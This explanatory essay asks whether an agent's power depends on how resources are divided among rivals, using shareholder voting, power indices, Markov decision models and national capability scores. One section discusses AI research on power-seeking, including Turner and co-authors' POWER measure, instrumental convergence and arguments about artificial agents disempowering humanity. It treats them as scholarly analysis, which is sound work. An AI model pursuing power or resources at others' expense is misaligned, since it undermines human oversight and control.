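# Whether an agent's power depends on how resources are distributed among rival agents

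## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In game theory, economics and political theory, an agent's power is, roughly, its ability to bring about outcomes it might want. Much of that ability comes from the resources the agent holds, such as votes, money, goods or weapons. In some theories, power depends only on the agent's own holding or its share of the total, while in others it also depends on who holds the rest.

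Suppose a company has 100 votes, a resolution needs 51 to pass, and one shareholder has 30. If one other person owns the remaining 70, that person decides every vote and the holder of 30 cannot affect the result. If seventy people own one vote each, the holder of 30 needs only 21 of them to carry a resolution, while opponents need 51 of the seventy to carry one. In a large listed company, the remaining 70 per cent would be spread among thousands of people. *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies* (Leech, 2002) puts the large holder's chance of being able to decide the outcome above 0.999 when the seventy vote independently at random. A formula in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) puts a different index at only 3/7 for a 30 per cent holder among very many tiny ones. Both measures are zero when one person owns the other 70.

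Real companies vary in this way. Leech examined 444 companies listed in London in the mid-1980s, none of which had a majority shareholder. In 85 of them the largest shareholder had between 20 and 30 per cent, but the second-largest holding varied widely. It was less than 10 per cent in 38 of these companies, between 10 and 20 per cent in another 38, and more than 20 per cent in the remaining nine.

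### The fixed-total test

The comparison between the two versions of the company works as a general test. We hold the agent's own resources and the rivals' combined total fixed, change only how that total is divided, and check whether the agent's power changes. A rival here is any other agent whose choices affect what the first agent's resources can achieve. Rivals need not be enemies, and the small shareholders may well turn out to be allies.

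Let the agent hold *r* and let the rivals hold *r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ, which add up to *R*. The division of *R* among the rivals is irrelevant if *r* and *R* alone determine the agent's power. To disprove the claim that division never matters, it is enough to find two divisions with the same sum *R* that leave the agent with different amounts of power.

A fair comparison must also hold other things fixed, including the rules. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) notes that a voter's power depends on the quota, the number of votes a coalition needs to win, as well as on the votes themselves. If the company's quota rises from 51 to 71 while shareholdings stay the same, the owner of 70 can no longer pass anything alone and the holder of 30 gains a veto.

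Rivals count as separate only if they make decisions independently. Seventy family members who have one vote each and always vote together count as one holder of 70 votes. Leech therefore combined the holdings of a founding family's members into a single block before calculating anything. The test varies the number and size of independent decision-makers, which a share register may not show accurately.

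Preferences are harder to deal with. When 70 votes pass from one owner to seventy, the new owners may want different things from the old one, so preferences can change along with the distribution of votes. Some measures avoid this problem by computing power from the rules and resources alone, which is called a priori power. Leech's index is one of these, and he acknowledges that it ignores preferences and the issues at stake.

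### Resources, power-to and power-over

A resource is anything an agent holds that can help it get outcomes it wants, including a position such as the chair of a committee. Power is what holding resources makes possible. In ordinary speech people treat the two as the same, and so do some theorists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a liberal feminist tradition that treats power as a good that society should share out more equally. It also describes the philosopher Iris Marion Young's objection that power is a relation and not a kind of stuff. Her objection does not settle whether an agent's power depends on how resources are divided among its rivals, because a 30 per cent share is already a relation to what other people hold, and it stays 30 per cent whether one person or seventy have the rest.

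Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defined a person's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Political theorists call this power-to. The political scientist Robert Dahl described power-over in 1957, proposing that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In the company with scattered owners, the holder of 30 has the power, or nearly the power, to get a new chairman elected. If the chief executive drops a planned takeover because the holder of 30 would vote it down, the holder also has power over the chief executive.

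Neither definition requires one person's power to make someone else worse off. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) points out that nothing in Hobbes's wording makes one person's good come at another's expense, and that a conscientious teacher benefits pupils by getting them to do things they would not otherwise do.

Theorists disagree about how the two notions fit together. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival camps. One reduces all social power to power over others, and the other takes power to effect outcomes as the core notion. *Power to and power over* (2012) treats the two phrases as names for two aspects of a single concept. The question about rivals' resources is primarily about power-to, since it concerns what an agent can achieve with its own resources. But most of what people achieve with votes or money they achieve through other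 people, so power-over is usually involved too.

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes the core notion of power as "the capacity to obtain what one might want". The word "might" allows an agent to have power without wanting to use it. John Stuart Mill deplored the authority that Victorian law gave him over his wife and may never have wished to use it, but he still had power over her because he would have got his way had he wanted to.

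An agent can also get its way without power. If a holder of 2 votes always happens to agree with a holder of 98, every decision goes as the small holder wishes, even though the small holder has no power. The political theorist Brian Barry called this luck, which he defined as the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) argues that later writers have relied too heavily on this definition and attributed to luck what is really the effect of power.

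### Preferences, games and coalitions

An agent's preferences are its ranking of possible outcomes. A utility function represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent is unsure which outcome will follow, its utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook chapter *Games in Normal Form* (2008) explains that these preferences need not be selfish, since an agent may like good things happening to others. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged, so we cannot use the raw numbers to show that one agent gains more than another.

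A game consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and each player's utility for every combination of actions. In the chapter's opening example, two people share a network, and each can run either software that slows down when the network is congested or a defective version that does not. If both slow down, each has a delay of 1 millisecond; if neither does, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one slows down, that user has a delay of 4 milliseconds and the other has none.

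A strategy is a rule for choosing among one's actions. It can be as simple as "always run the defective version", or it can pick at random with set probabilities. Here the defective version is better whatever the other user does, because 0 beats 1 and 3 beats 4. Both users therefore run it and both wait 3 milliseconds. That pair of strategies is an equilibrium: neither user can gain by changing only their own strategy, although both would prefer the outcome in which both slow down. (The game is better known as the Prisoner's Dilemma.)

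In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. For example, two people each show a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes both if they differ. According to the same chapter, the concept is much less useful with more than two players, because adding a bystander whose payoff makes up the difference makes any game constant-sum. This is a problem for the present question because dividing a total among rivals requires at least two rivals besides the agent itself, so the fixed-total test always involves at least three agents.

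A fixed stock of resources does not make a game constant-sum either. The payoffs that must sum to a constant are utilities, not money or votes, as the forum essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* argues. The company's votes are fixed at 100, but all the shareholders can gain, in proportion to their shares, if they replace a bad chief executive with a good one.

A coalition is a group of agents who act together. Coalitional game theory takes the coalition as its basic unit and assigns each possible coalition a value, the amount it can secure for its members. *Coalitional Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, says the theory's two central questions are which coalition will form and how that coalition should divide what it gets.

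Leech gives the example of a company with three shareholders who own 49, 49 and 2 per cent. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 if it does not. Each shareholder alone is worth 0 and any pair is worth 1, so the smallest shareholder is as useful a partner as either of the others. To apply the fixed-total test, we can change the two large holdings to 60 and 38 per cent. The smallest shareholder still has 2 per cent and still faces two rivals with 98 per cent between them, but the owner of 60 per cent no longer needs a partner, so the smallest shareholder's votes are useless. The number of rivals therefore does not fully describe how their resources are divided.

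All of this takes the players' preferences as given. Read observes that formal game theory assumes preferences are fixed and unaffected by the interaction, whereas theorists as different as Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault wrote about how power relations change what people want. The word "learned" can then mean that an agent acquires its preferences through learning, as when a run of good dividends leads an investor to prefer cautious management. It can also mean that one agent learns what another wants, as when the holder of 30 finds out which small shareholders dislike the chairman. In that case, nobody's preferences need to change.

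### Amount, share and division

Three claims about resources sound alike and are easy to confuse.

The amount claim is that an agent's power depends on how much of a resource it holds. A household with a month's grain in a safe store can eat for a month, however much grain the neighbours have.

According to the share claim, an agent's power depends only on its fraction of the total resources. Someone with 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle has a 30 per cent chance of winning the prize. That chance is the same whether one person or seventy bought the other tickets, but it falls to 15 per cent if the organisers sell another 100 tickets to other people.

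The division claim is that an agent's power also depends on how the rest of the total is divided among its rivals, as it did in the company.

The fixed-total test can confirm or refute the division claim, but it cannot distinguish the amount claim from the share claim, because both predict no change. Separating those two requires changing the total, as the raffle organisers did.

The share claim has had practical consequences. Leech reports that the London Stock Exchange's listing rules defined a controlling shareholder as one who determines at least 30 per cent of the votes, and that the threshold is often set at 20 per cent in empirical research. A fixed threshold depends only on the largest holder's share. Leech argues that 20 per cent may amount to control in one company and not in another, depending on how widely the other shares are dispersed. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932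 study of American corporations is the source of the 20 per cent figure, themselves let it vary with the other shareholdings.

The share claim is sometimes nearly right. *Approximating power by weights* (2018) describes mathematical results in which, under certain technical conditions, each voter's power is close to their share of the votes. The gap between power and share depends partly on the size of the largest single holding, which is partly a matter of how the votes are divided. So when share predicts power well in a voting body, that doesn't prove the division is irrelevant, because the body may just have no very large voter.

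### The competing views

On the simplest view, an agent's power depends only on the amount of resources it has, or on its share of the total. Studies of voting often equate power with being pivotal, which means turning a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The two best-known power indices, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, are both probabilities of casting the decisive vote. On exchange views, a resource gives power to the extent that others depend on it and will give something up to get it. Similarly, the political scientist Keith Dowding, whom Lukes and Haglund quote, traces social power to what each party can offer when it bargains with the others.

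*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an artificial intelligence paper by Alex Turner and co-authors, defines a measure called POWER. An agent's POWER is roughly the best value it could attain, averaged over a range of goals it might have. This definition is for a single agent, and later work, including a project by Jacob Stavrianos with Turner as mentor, considers several agents.

Writers across these views also disagree about whether power is scarce, meaning that one agent's gain must be another's loss. Read argues that it need not be, disagreeing with a long line of writers on war and politics. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that POWER is scarce in the special case of constant-sum games.

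## The view that an agent's own amount or share of resources is enough

Measuring an agent's power would be much easier if we could ignore how the remaining resources are divided among its rivals. Two accounts of power seem to allow this, because neither includes that division in its measure. Some philosophers and computer scientists measure power by the range of outcomes an agent can reach, and many scholars of international politics measure a state's power by its share of the world's resources.

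### Power as the range of outcomes an agent can reach

Money helps its owner whether the owner wants to travel, open a shop or endow a church. A prisoner in a locked cell can do none of these things. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines a measure, POWER, that averages over many possible goals, so it is higher for the person with money than for the prisoner.

The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, such as being inside the cell or outside it, and chooses an action. The state and the action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* assigns each state a number for how good it is for the agent, so each reward function represents one possible goal. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The definition is:

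POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward one step from now is worth γ times the same reward now, and a reward two steps from now is worth γ² times as much. *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows the best policy for its reward function. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't control the reward there. E means the average over a distribution of reward functions, since we want to know how well the agent could do with many different goals.

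The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of reward per step. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ) and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns that total back into 1.

Suppose the agent can move from *s* to any of *n* other states and then stay there for good. If the best of these gives a reward of *r* per step, *V*\* is *R*(*s*) + *r*γ/(1 − γ). The subtraction and rescaling leave only *r*, so POWER in this case is the average reward of the best available option.

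Now suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With one option, the average reward is 1/2. With two options, the chance that both rewards are below some number *x* is *x*², so the average of the larger one is 2/3. With *n* options, the average of the largest is *n*/(*n* + 1), so three options give 3/4. Each extra option adds less than the one before, with the second adding 1/6 and the third 1/12.

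An agent with only one option has no choice to make, but its POWER is 1/2 rather than zero because it sometimes happens to like the only thing it can get. Barry called this luck. Differences in POWER are therefore more informative than the level itself.

A state's POWER also depends on which goals we average over. If we knew that the agent wanted only to be in one particular dead end, that dead end would have the highest POWER. To avoid relying on a single distribution of rewards, Turner and co-authors take any distribution, swap which states get which rewards in every possible way, and compare states across the results. If one state offers the same options as another, apart from the labels, plus some extra ones, it has more POWER than the other under at least as many of the swapped distributions as it has less.

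An agent's best move is not always the one with the most POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads towards three final states and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads towards only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first move is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the agent's favourite is the one state that only the first move leads towards.

### Rivals as part of the environment

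The formula for POWER has no separate term for rivals, because the probabilities of the next state already account for their actions. In the computer game Pac-Man, which the paper uses as an example, ghosts chase the player and end the game if they catch it. To calculate the player's POWER, we need to know how the ghosts move, but not what they want or whether they are agents. Similarly, the holder of 30 votes in the earlier company could use one forecast of how the thousands of small shareholders will vote.

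This is an advantage when other people's behaviour is stable. For example, a driver planning a journey needs to know how heavy the traffic will be, but not who owns the cars.

The method has a problem when rivals respond to the agent's goals. POWER is an average over many goals, and it assumes that the environment's probabilities are the same whichever goal the agent pursues. Suppose a majority owner votes against whatever the holder of 30 proposes. The model can handle this, since the holder can get its way by proposing the opposite of what it wants. But if the owner works out what the holder really wants and votes against that, the owner's behaviour depends on the holder's goal, and no single set of probabilities can describe the environment for every goal.

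A related problem is that POWER assumes the agent follows the best policy, whether or not it could find that policy. One possible policy is to choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* therefore includes a variant that counts only the policies an agent can work out. The difference matters more when the environment includes other people, because finding the best policy then requires knowing how each of them will react.

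Finally, the formula describes one agent at a time, so it does not show what happens to the others when that agent gains POWER. The paper conjectures that agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledges that nobody had yet formally worked out when this happens.

### Why some positions cannot be ranked

Calculating POWER requires specifying a distribution of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far we can compare agents' positions without one. He represents an agent's position as a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events ahead of it that ends in possible outcomes. Each strategy available to the agent gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery and measures the agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose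 from.

He defines four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another:

- **Inclusion:** the agent can choose every lottery that the other position offers, and at least one more. A shareholder who can install either Anne or Bill as chairman has more power in this sense than one who can install only Anne.
- **Interiority:** the agent can choose every lottery that the other position offers and can also improve on each of them in any direction, by moving a little probability from any outcome to any other. If Anne, Bill and Carol are the only candidates, a shareholder who can install any of them has more power in this sense than one who can only raise a candidate's chance from a third to a half.
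- **Permuted inclusion:** this is the same as inclusion, except that it doesn't matter which outcomes are involved. A shareholder who can install Anne or Bill now has more power than one who can install only Carol.
- **Permuted interiority:** this relaxes interiority in the same way.

Tarsney suggests that general-purpose resources such as money and energy give power in the second sense, because they help with whatever the agent wants to do. He adds that this is quite idealized. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so even the first two relations will rarely rank a real agent's options.

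The two permuted relations can rank more pairs, but they still leave some unranked. Suppose there are four candidates for chairman. In one position, a shareholder can strike out one candidate, and a fair draw then decides among the other three. In another, the shareholder can back one candidate, who then wins with probability 1/2, while each of the others wins with probability 1/6.

Which position gives more power depends on what the shareholder wants. A shareholder who would be happy with anyone except Carol can guarantee a good result by striking her out, whereas backing someone else leaves Carol a 1/6 chance of winning. A shareholder who would be happy only with Anne does better by backing her, which gives her a 1/2 chance, than by striking out someone else, which gives her 1/3. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that any complete ranking of positions will sometimes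 fail to predict which position an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

If a new division of rivals' votes meant that a shareholder could no longer promote a candidate but could now block one, we would know that the shareholder's power had changed. There might be no answer, though, to whether it had increased or decreased.

Tarsney also notes that power in his sense is "not inherently rivalrous". He imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the rest would defer. Each friend could therefore get any pizza, so each has absolute power when considered separately, with the others' dispositions held fixed. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and will not give way.

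Both papers use their definitions to examine instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would find certain things, such as power, worth pursuing. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that leading defences of this claim, including the theorems about POWER, do not show that artificial agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity.

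### Power as a share of the world's resources

Researchers who study war need to compare the power of nearly two hundred states over two centuries. They cannot draw a decision tree for each state, so they usually count resources. The Correlates of War project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* data set covers 1816 to 2022 and includes the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the project describes as the most widely used indicator of national capability.

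CINC has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each year, the project adds up each component across all states and works out each state's share of the total. A state's score is the average of its six shares. If *x*ₖ is a state's amount of component *k* and *X*ₖ is the world total, the score is:

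CINC = (*x*₁/*X*₁ + *x*₂/*X*₂ + … + *x*₆/*X*₆)/6

A state's score can therefore fall while its army and economy grow, if those of other states grow faster. A single error in the data can also change the score considerably. An earlier version of the data set gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correcting the error lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. It must also have raised every other state's share of military personnel by roughly half or more, although their armies had not changed.

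The case for using shares comes largely from realism, the school of thought that explains international politics by the distribution of power among states. A government learns little from an army's absolute size, because a force of 100,000 is large compared with one of 50,000 but small compared with one of 500,000. According to Guzzini's *Structural power* (1993), traditional realists identify the means that have proved most effective in past confrontations and measure what share of them each state controls. They use these shares to work out states' relative positions and give policy advice.

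This explains why a state's total should be compared with other states' totals, but not why the division of resources among those states should be ignored. The best argument for ignoring it is probably that alliances change. A government planning its defences for the next twenty years cannot know which of its rivals will be on the same side. If it wants to be safe even if they all unite against it, it needs to know their combined strength. Some contest formulas also make an agent's chance of winning exactly equal to its share of the total effort.

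However, planning for the worst case is cautious and does not measure what a state can usually achieve. States often have allies, and whether a suitable ally exists can depend on how resources are divided among the other states.

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) claims less for CINC than some of the index's users do. It defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence, and says that power and material capabilities "are not identical". The index was designed to capture what scholars agree are the main components of capability, not to be the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crises or war. The documentation also mentions growing evidence that capability and success differ in important ways.

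The compilers also explain why they left out geography. An island is often easier to defend than a landlocked country and has fewer close neighbours to quarrel with. But location concerns the relationship between particular states, and the compilers wanted characteristics of individual states that they could compare across the world. The same reasoning would exclude how rivals' resources are divided. CINC omits this division because it is built from characteristics of individual states, so the omission is not evidence that the division is unimportant.

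### Whether power resources are interchangeable

Averaging six shares treats different resources as substitutes, so states that could do very different things can have the same score. A state with 20 per cent of the world's population, city-dwellers and energy consumption, and none of the other three components, would score 0.10. So would a state with 20 per cent of the world's steel production, soldiers and military spending, and none of the rest.

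In a well-known objection to this view, Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) argues that a resource gives power only in a particular context. Following Harold and Margaret Sprout, Baldwin calls this context a policy-contingency framework, which specifies who is trying to get whom to do what. Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they were of little use for rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea had captured. A resource can even become a liability. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be sure to lose.

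Money differs from political resources because its owner can exchange it for many other things. Someone who owns an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. In Baldwin's example, a government that can deter a nuclear attack has no comparable way to turn that ability into leadership of the Third World. He calls political resources much less fungible than money. He accepts that fungibility is a matter of degree, and expects money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to be useful in more situations than most other resources.

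Baldwin was trying to explain why states with large resources often fail to get their way, as the United States failed in Vietnam. Defenders of general measures can reply that the state had the power but used it badly, through incompetence, bad luck or a lack of will. Baldwin likens this explanation to saying that a player had the cards but played them poorly. His own explanation is that the player had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", meaning that the state's resources were unsuited to what it was trying to do.

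Both things surely happen, but the first explanation can be given after every failure. If we say that a state with a large share wasted its power whenever it lost, no outcome could show that the share was a bad measure. Guzzini describes a similar circularity in traditional realism, which explained outcomes by power and sometimes also judged power by outcomes. Baldwin's explanation is easier to test because it requires us to say beforehand which resources should matter in which kind of dispute.

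Kenneth Waltz gave a different reply. He was the leading figure in neorealism, a later version of the theory that borrows from economics. The French theorist Raymond Aron had argued that economists can put different choices on a single scale only because they have money, and that neither power nor the national interest can play the same role. According to Guzzini, Waltz answered that the lack of a common measure is a problem in applying the theory, not in the theory itself. Guzzini thinks this misses Aron's point, which was that the national interest is not theoretically similar to utility in economics.

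Waltz's reply may be enough to defend a theory that uses only the idea of relative power. It helps less with an index, which requires numbers. Whoever builds the index has to decide how much steel counts as much as one soldier, and CINC's equal weights are one of many possible choices.

Baldwin's objection is about different kinds of resources, not who owns them, so it does not show that the division among rivals matters. It does limit where we can apply the fixed-total test, which requires a total that we can hold constant while dividing it in different ways. Votes in one company add up to such a total, but one rival's tanks and another's oil do so only if we first choose a rate for converting one into the other.

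### What each account predicts under the fixed-total test

The two accounts give different answers when only the division of the rivals' total changes.

On the first account, the agent's power stays the same if the new division of resources leaves its options and their probabilities unchanged. This is true of the household with a month's grain in a safe store. But if the division affects how rivals behave, it can change the agent's options, and the agent's POWER can change with them.

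The company with 100 votes shows how much an agent's POWER can change while its own 30 votes and its rivals' total of 70 stay the same. Suppose a resolution either passes or fails for good, and the reward from each result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When one person owns the other 70 votes, the holder of 30 cannot affect the result, so its POWER is 1/2. When seventy people have one vote each and vote independently at random, the holder of 30 can almost always get the result it prefers, and its POWER is just under 2/3.

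The range account therefore does not support the claim that an agent's own resources are enough. It still depends on how resources are divided among rivals, but treats that division as part of the environment. It also depends on how the rivals will behave. If all seventy small shareholders were certain to vote against the resolution, the holder's POWER would be 1/2 again.

On the share account, an agent's power stays the same however the remaining resources are divided among its rivals. Take a state with 20 per cent of each of CINC's six components. Its score is 0.20 whether a single rival has the other 80 per cent or eight rivals have 10 per cent each. But in the first case its rival has four times its resources. In the second, the state has twice the resources of any other, and an alliance with four of them would control 60 per cent of the total.

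A realist could accept all this and say that the score measures one state's power, while the distribution across all the states explains what happens between them. This is a reasonable distinction, but it uses "power" to mean what a state has, not what it can bring about. If power is the ability to bring about outcomes, the state with eight smaller rivals probably has more of it, unless those eight always act together.

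## The view that power is being needed to complete a winning coalition

Voting theorists hold that an agent has power to the extent that winning coalitions need it. They measure this need by counting how often the agent's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. An agent's share of the total resources does not show whether others need it as an ally.

### The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

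In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of this kind in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, voters join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The voter whose votes first bring the total high enough to win is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' indices add up to 1.

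Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2021), in *Inconsistent weighting in weighted voting games*, use the example of three voters with 50, 30 and 20 votes. A proposal needs more than half of the 100 votes. The three can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | 50, 80, 100 | holder of 30 |
| 50, 20, 30 | 50, 70, 100 | holder of 20 |
| 30, 50, 20 | 30, 80, 100 | holder of 50 |
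| 30, 20, 50 | 30, 50, 100 | holder of 50 |
| 20, 50, 30 | 20, 70, 100 | holder of 50 |
| 20, 30, 50 | 20, 50, 100 | holder of 50 |

The holder of 50 is pivotal in four of the six orders and has an index of 2/3. The other two are pivotal once each, so each has an index of 1/6.

John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a different count in 1965, which considers only which coalitions are possible and ignores the order of joining. The winning coalitions here are 50 with 30, 50 with 20, and all three together. Either member of a winning pair could make it lose by leaving. When all three are together, only the holder of 50 could do so, because that holder can still win with either of the others. The holder of 50 therefore has three of the five pivotal positions and the others have one each, so the normalised Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

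The absolute version of Banzhaf's measure is the probability that a voter decides the result if each of the others tosses a fair coin. For the holder of 30, there are four equally likely cases: neither of the other two voters supports the proposal, only the holder of 50 does, only the holder of 20 does, or both do. The holder of 30 decides the result only when the holder of 50 is the sole supporter, so the absolute measure is 1/4. Leech's figure of more than 0.999 for a 30 per cent shareholder facing seventy small ones is an absolute Banzhaf measure, whereas the figure of 3/7 for a similar company is a Shapley–Shubik index.

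In a larger body of *n* voters, suppose one voter can turn a losing coalition of *t* others into a winning one. Those *t* voters can join before that voter in *t*! orders, and the remaining *n* − *t* − 1 can join afterward in (*n* − *t* − 1)! orders. This coalition therefore adds *t*!(*n* − *t* − 1)!/*n*! to the voter's Shapley–Shubik index. It adds 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to the voter's absolute Banzhaf measure, regardless of the coalition's size.

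Both indices give the holders of 30 and 20 the same value, since each can win only with the holder of 50. Béal and colleagues prove that in any body of three or four voters with different numbers of votes, at least two voters are interchangeable in this way. One of their real cases is the Communauté des bords de Vire, a group of three French municipalities that existed from 1992 to 2005. The municipalities had 7, 5 and 3 of its 15 seats, but any two had a majority, so each had an index of 1/3.

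### A holder of 30 votes

We return to the company in which one shareholder has 30 of the 100 votes, and now divide the other 70 in more ways. A resolution still needs more than 50 votes.

| Rivals' holdings | Shapley–Shubik index of the holder of 30 |
|---|---|
| 70 | 0 |
| 50 and 20 | 1/6 |
| 35 and 35 | 1/3 |
| seven holders of 10 | 3/8 |
| a mass of tiny holders | 3/7 |

If the other two shareholders hold 50 and 20, the holder of 30 is pivotal only when it joins second, after the holder of 50. If they hold 35 each, any two shareholders can win, so whoever joins second is pivotal, and the holder of 30 joins second in a third of the orders.

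Against seven holders of 10 votes each, the holder of 30 has eight equally likely places in the order. It is pivotal if three, four or five of the others have already joined, because they then have between 30 and 50 votes and its 30 take the total above 50. If only two have joined, the total reaches exactly 50, which is not enough. The holder of 30 is therefore pivotal in three of the eight places, a probability of 3/8. Against seventy holders of one vote each, it is pivotal in 30 of 71 places, a probability of about 0.42.

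The last figure in the table comes from a model that John Milnor and Shapley developed in *Values of Large Games II* (1978). It has a few major voters and an "ocean" of individually insignificant voters. If there is one major voter with a fraction *w* of the votes, where *w* is less than 1/2, the ocean has the remaining 1 − *w*.

In a random order, the major voter is equally likely to join at any point. The fraction of all votes already in the coalition when it joins is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 − *w*. The major voter is pivotal if this fraction is more than 1/2 − *w* but no more than 1/2. That range has width *w*, so the chance of being pivotal is:

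index = *w*/(1 − *w*)

With *w* = 0.3, the index is 3/7. It is always larger than the voter's share, and it approaches 1 as the share approaches a half. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002), credits the formula to Shapley and N. Z. Shapiro. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games with Application* analyses one big voter among many small ones without letting the small voters' weights approach zero.

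The holder of 30 can lose power when its rivals become more scattered, although the table may suggest that it always gains. Suppose three rivals have 24, 23 and 23 votes. The holder of 30 can win with any one of them, while any two of them without it have at most 47. It is pivotal if it joins second or third of the four, so its index is 1/2, more than it has against the ocean. If the 70 votes are instead in four blocks of 18, 18, 17 and 17, the holder of 30 needs two partners, and any three of its rivals can win without it. It is then pivotal only if it joins third of the five, so its index is 1/5.

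### A holder of 10 votes

The exceptions are more striking for a smaller shareholder. A holder of 10 votes has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/9 when the other 90 are spread across an ocean of tiny shareholders. If two rivals hold 45 each instead, any two of the three shareholders can win together, so concentration among the rivals triples the small holder's index to 1/3.

Concentrating votes among fewer rivals does not reliably help the holder of 10 either. If we divide the other 90 votes equally among two, four, six or eight rivals, the holder's index is 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 or 1/9. If we divide them equally among one, three, five or seven rivals, it is zero. An even number of equal rivals can split into two halves of 45 and leave the decision to the holder of 10. If there are three rivals with 30 votes each, at least two must take the same side, and their 60 votes win without the holder of 10.

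The Banzhaf index gives a different comparison between facing an ocean and facing two large rivals. Leech describes how to calculate it by assuming that half the ocean's votes support any proposal and working out how many more votes the major voters must supply. An ocean of 90 supplies 45, so a proposal needs just over 5 more. The holder of 10 can supply these alone and has a normalised Banzhaf index of 1. Against two holders of 45, its index is 1/3, the same as on the Shapley–Shubik index.

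The two indices differ because they correspond to different assumptions about how the tiny shareholders vote. One corresponds to each of them tossing a fair coin, in which case a very large number of them will split almost evenly and the 10 votes will nearly always decide the result. The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to all voters sharing the same unknown probability of voting yes, with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The tiny shareholders might then split 80 to 10 as easily as 45 to 45, and the 10 votes would usually be irrelevant. It is disputed whether either assumption can stand in for people's actual preferences.

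A holder of 10 votes is sometimes pivotal against two holders of 45 but never against three holders of 30, so its power falls to zero on both indices when the other 90 votes move from two people to three. If those 90 votes are instead spread across an ocean of very small holders, whether the holder of 10 is worse off than against two large rivals depends on the index.

### Losing votes and gaining power

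The division of rivals' votes can affect a voter's power more than a change in the voter's own votes does. In *The inevitability of the "paradox of redistribution" in the allocation of voting*, Fischer and Schotter (1978) show that a voter can lose votes and still gain power on both indices.

In their example, three voters share 100 votes, and a decision needs more than 70. At first they have 55, 35 and 10 votes. The two largest voters can win together but not without each other, so each has an index of 1/2 and the smallest has an index of 0. When the votes change to 50, 25 and 25, the largest voter can win with either of the others, but they cannot win without it. Although it has lost five votes, its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and its Banzhaf index from 1/2 to 3/5.

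This example is not a clean case of the fixed-total test, because it changes the largest voter's own votes as well as the division of the rest. Fischer and Schotter also give the distribution 55, 23 and 22, which has the same indices as 50, 25 and 25. Comparing it with 55, 35 and 10 isolates the effect of division, since the largest voter has 55 votes and its rivals have 45 in both cases. The largest voter's Shapley–Shubik index rises from 1/2 when its rivals have 35 and 10 votes to 2/3 when they have 23 and 22, because it no longer depends on one particular partner.

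Within a given body, a voter with more votes than a colleague always has at least as much power as that colleague. The paradox appears only when we compare one distribution of votes with another.

Fischer and Schotter then prove that the paradox can occur in every voting body with enough members. They start by showing that a voter with almost no votes can have considerable power if the other votes are distributed in a certain way. In one of their examples, a decision by eight voters needs more than 70 per cent of the votes. The first voter has 1 per cent, the second 69.25 per cent, the third 29.25 per cent and the other five 0.1 per cent each.

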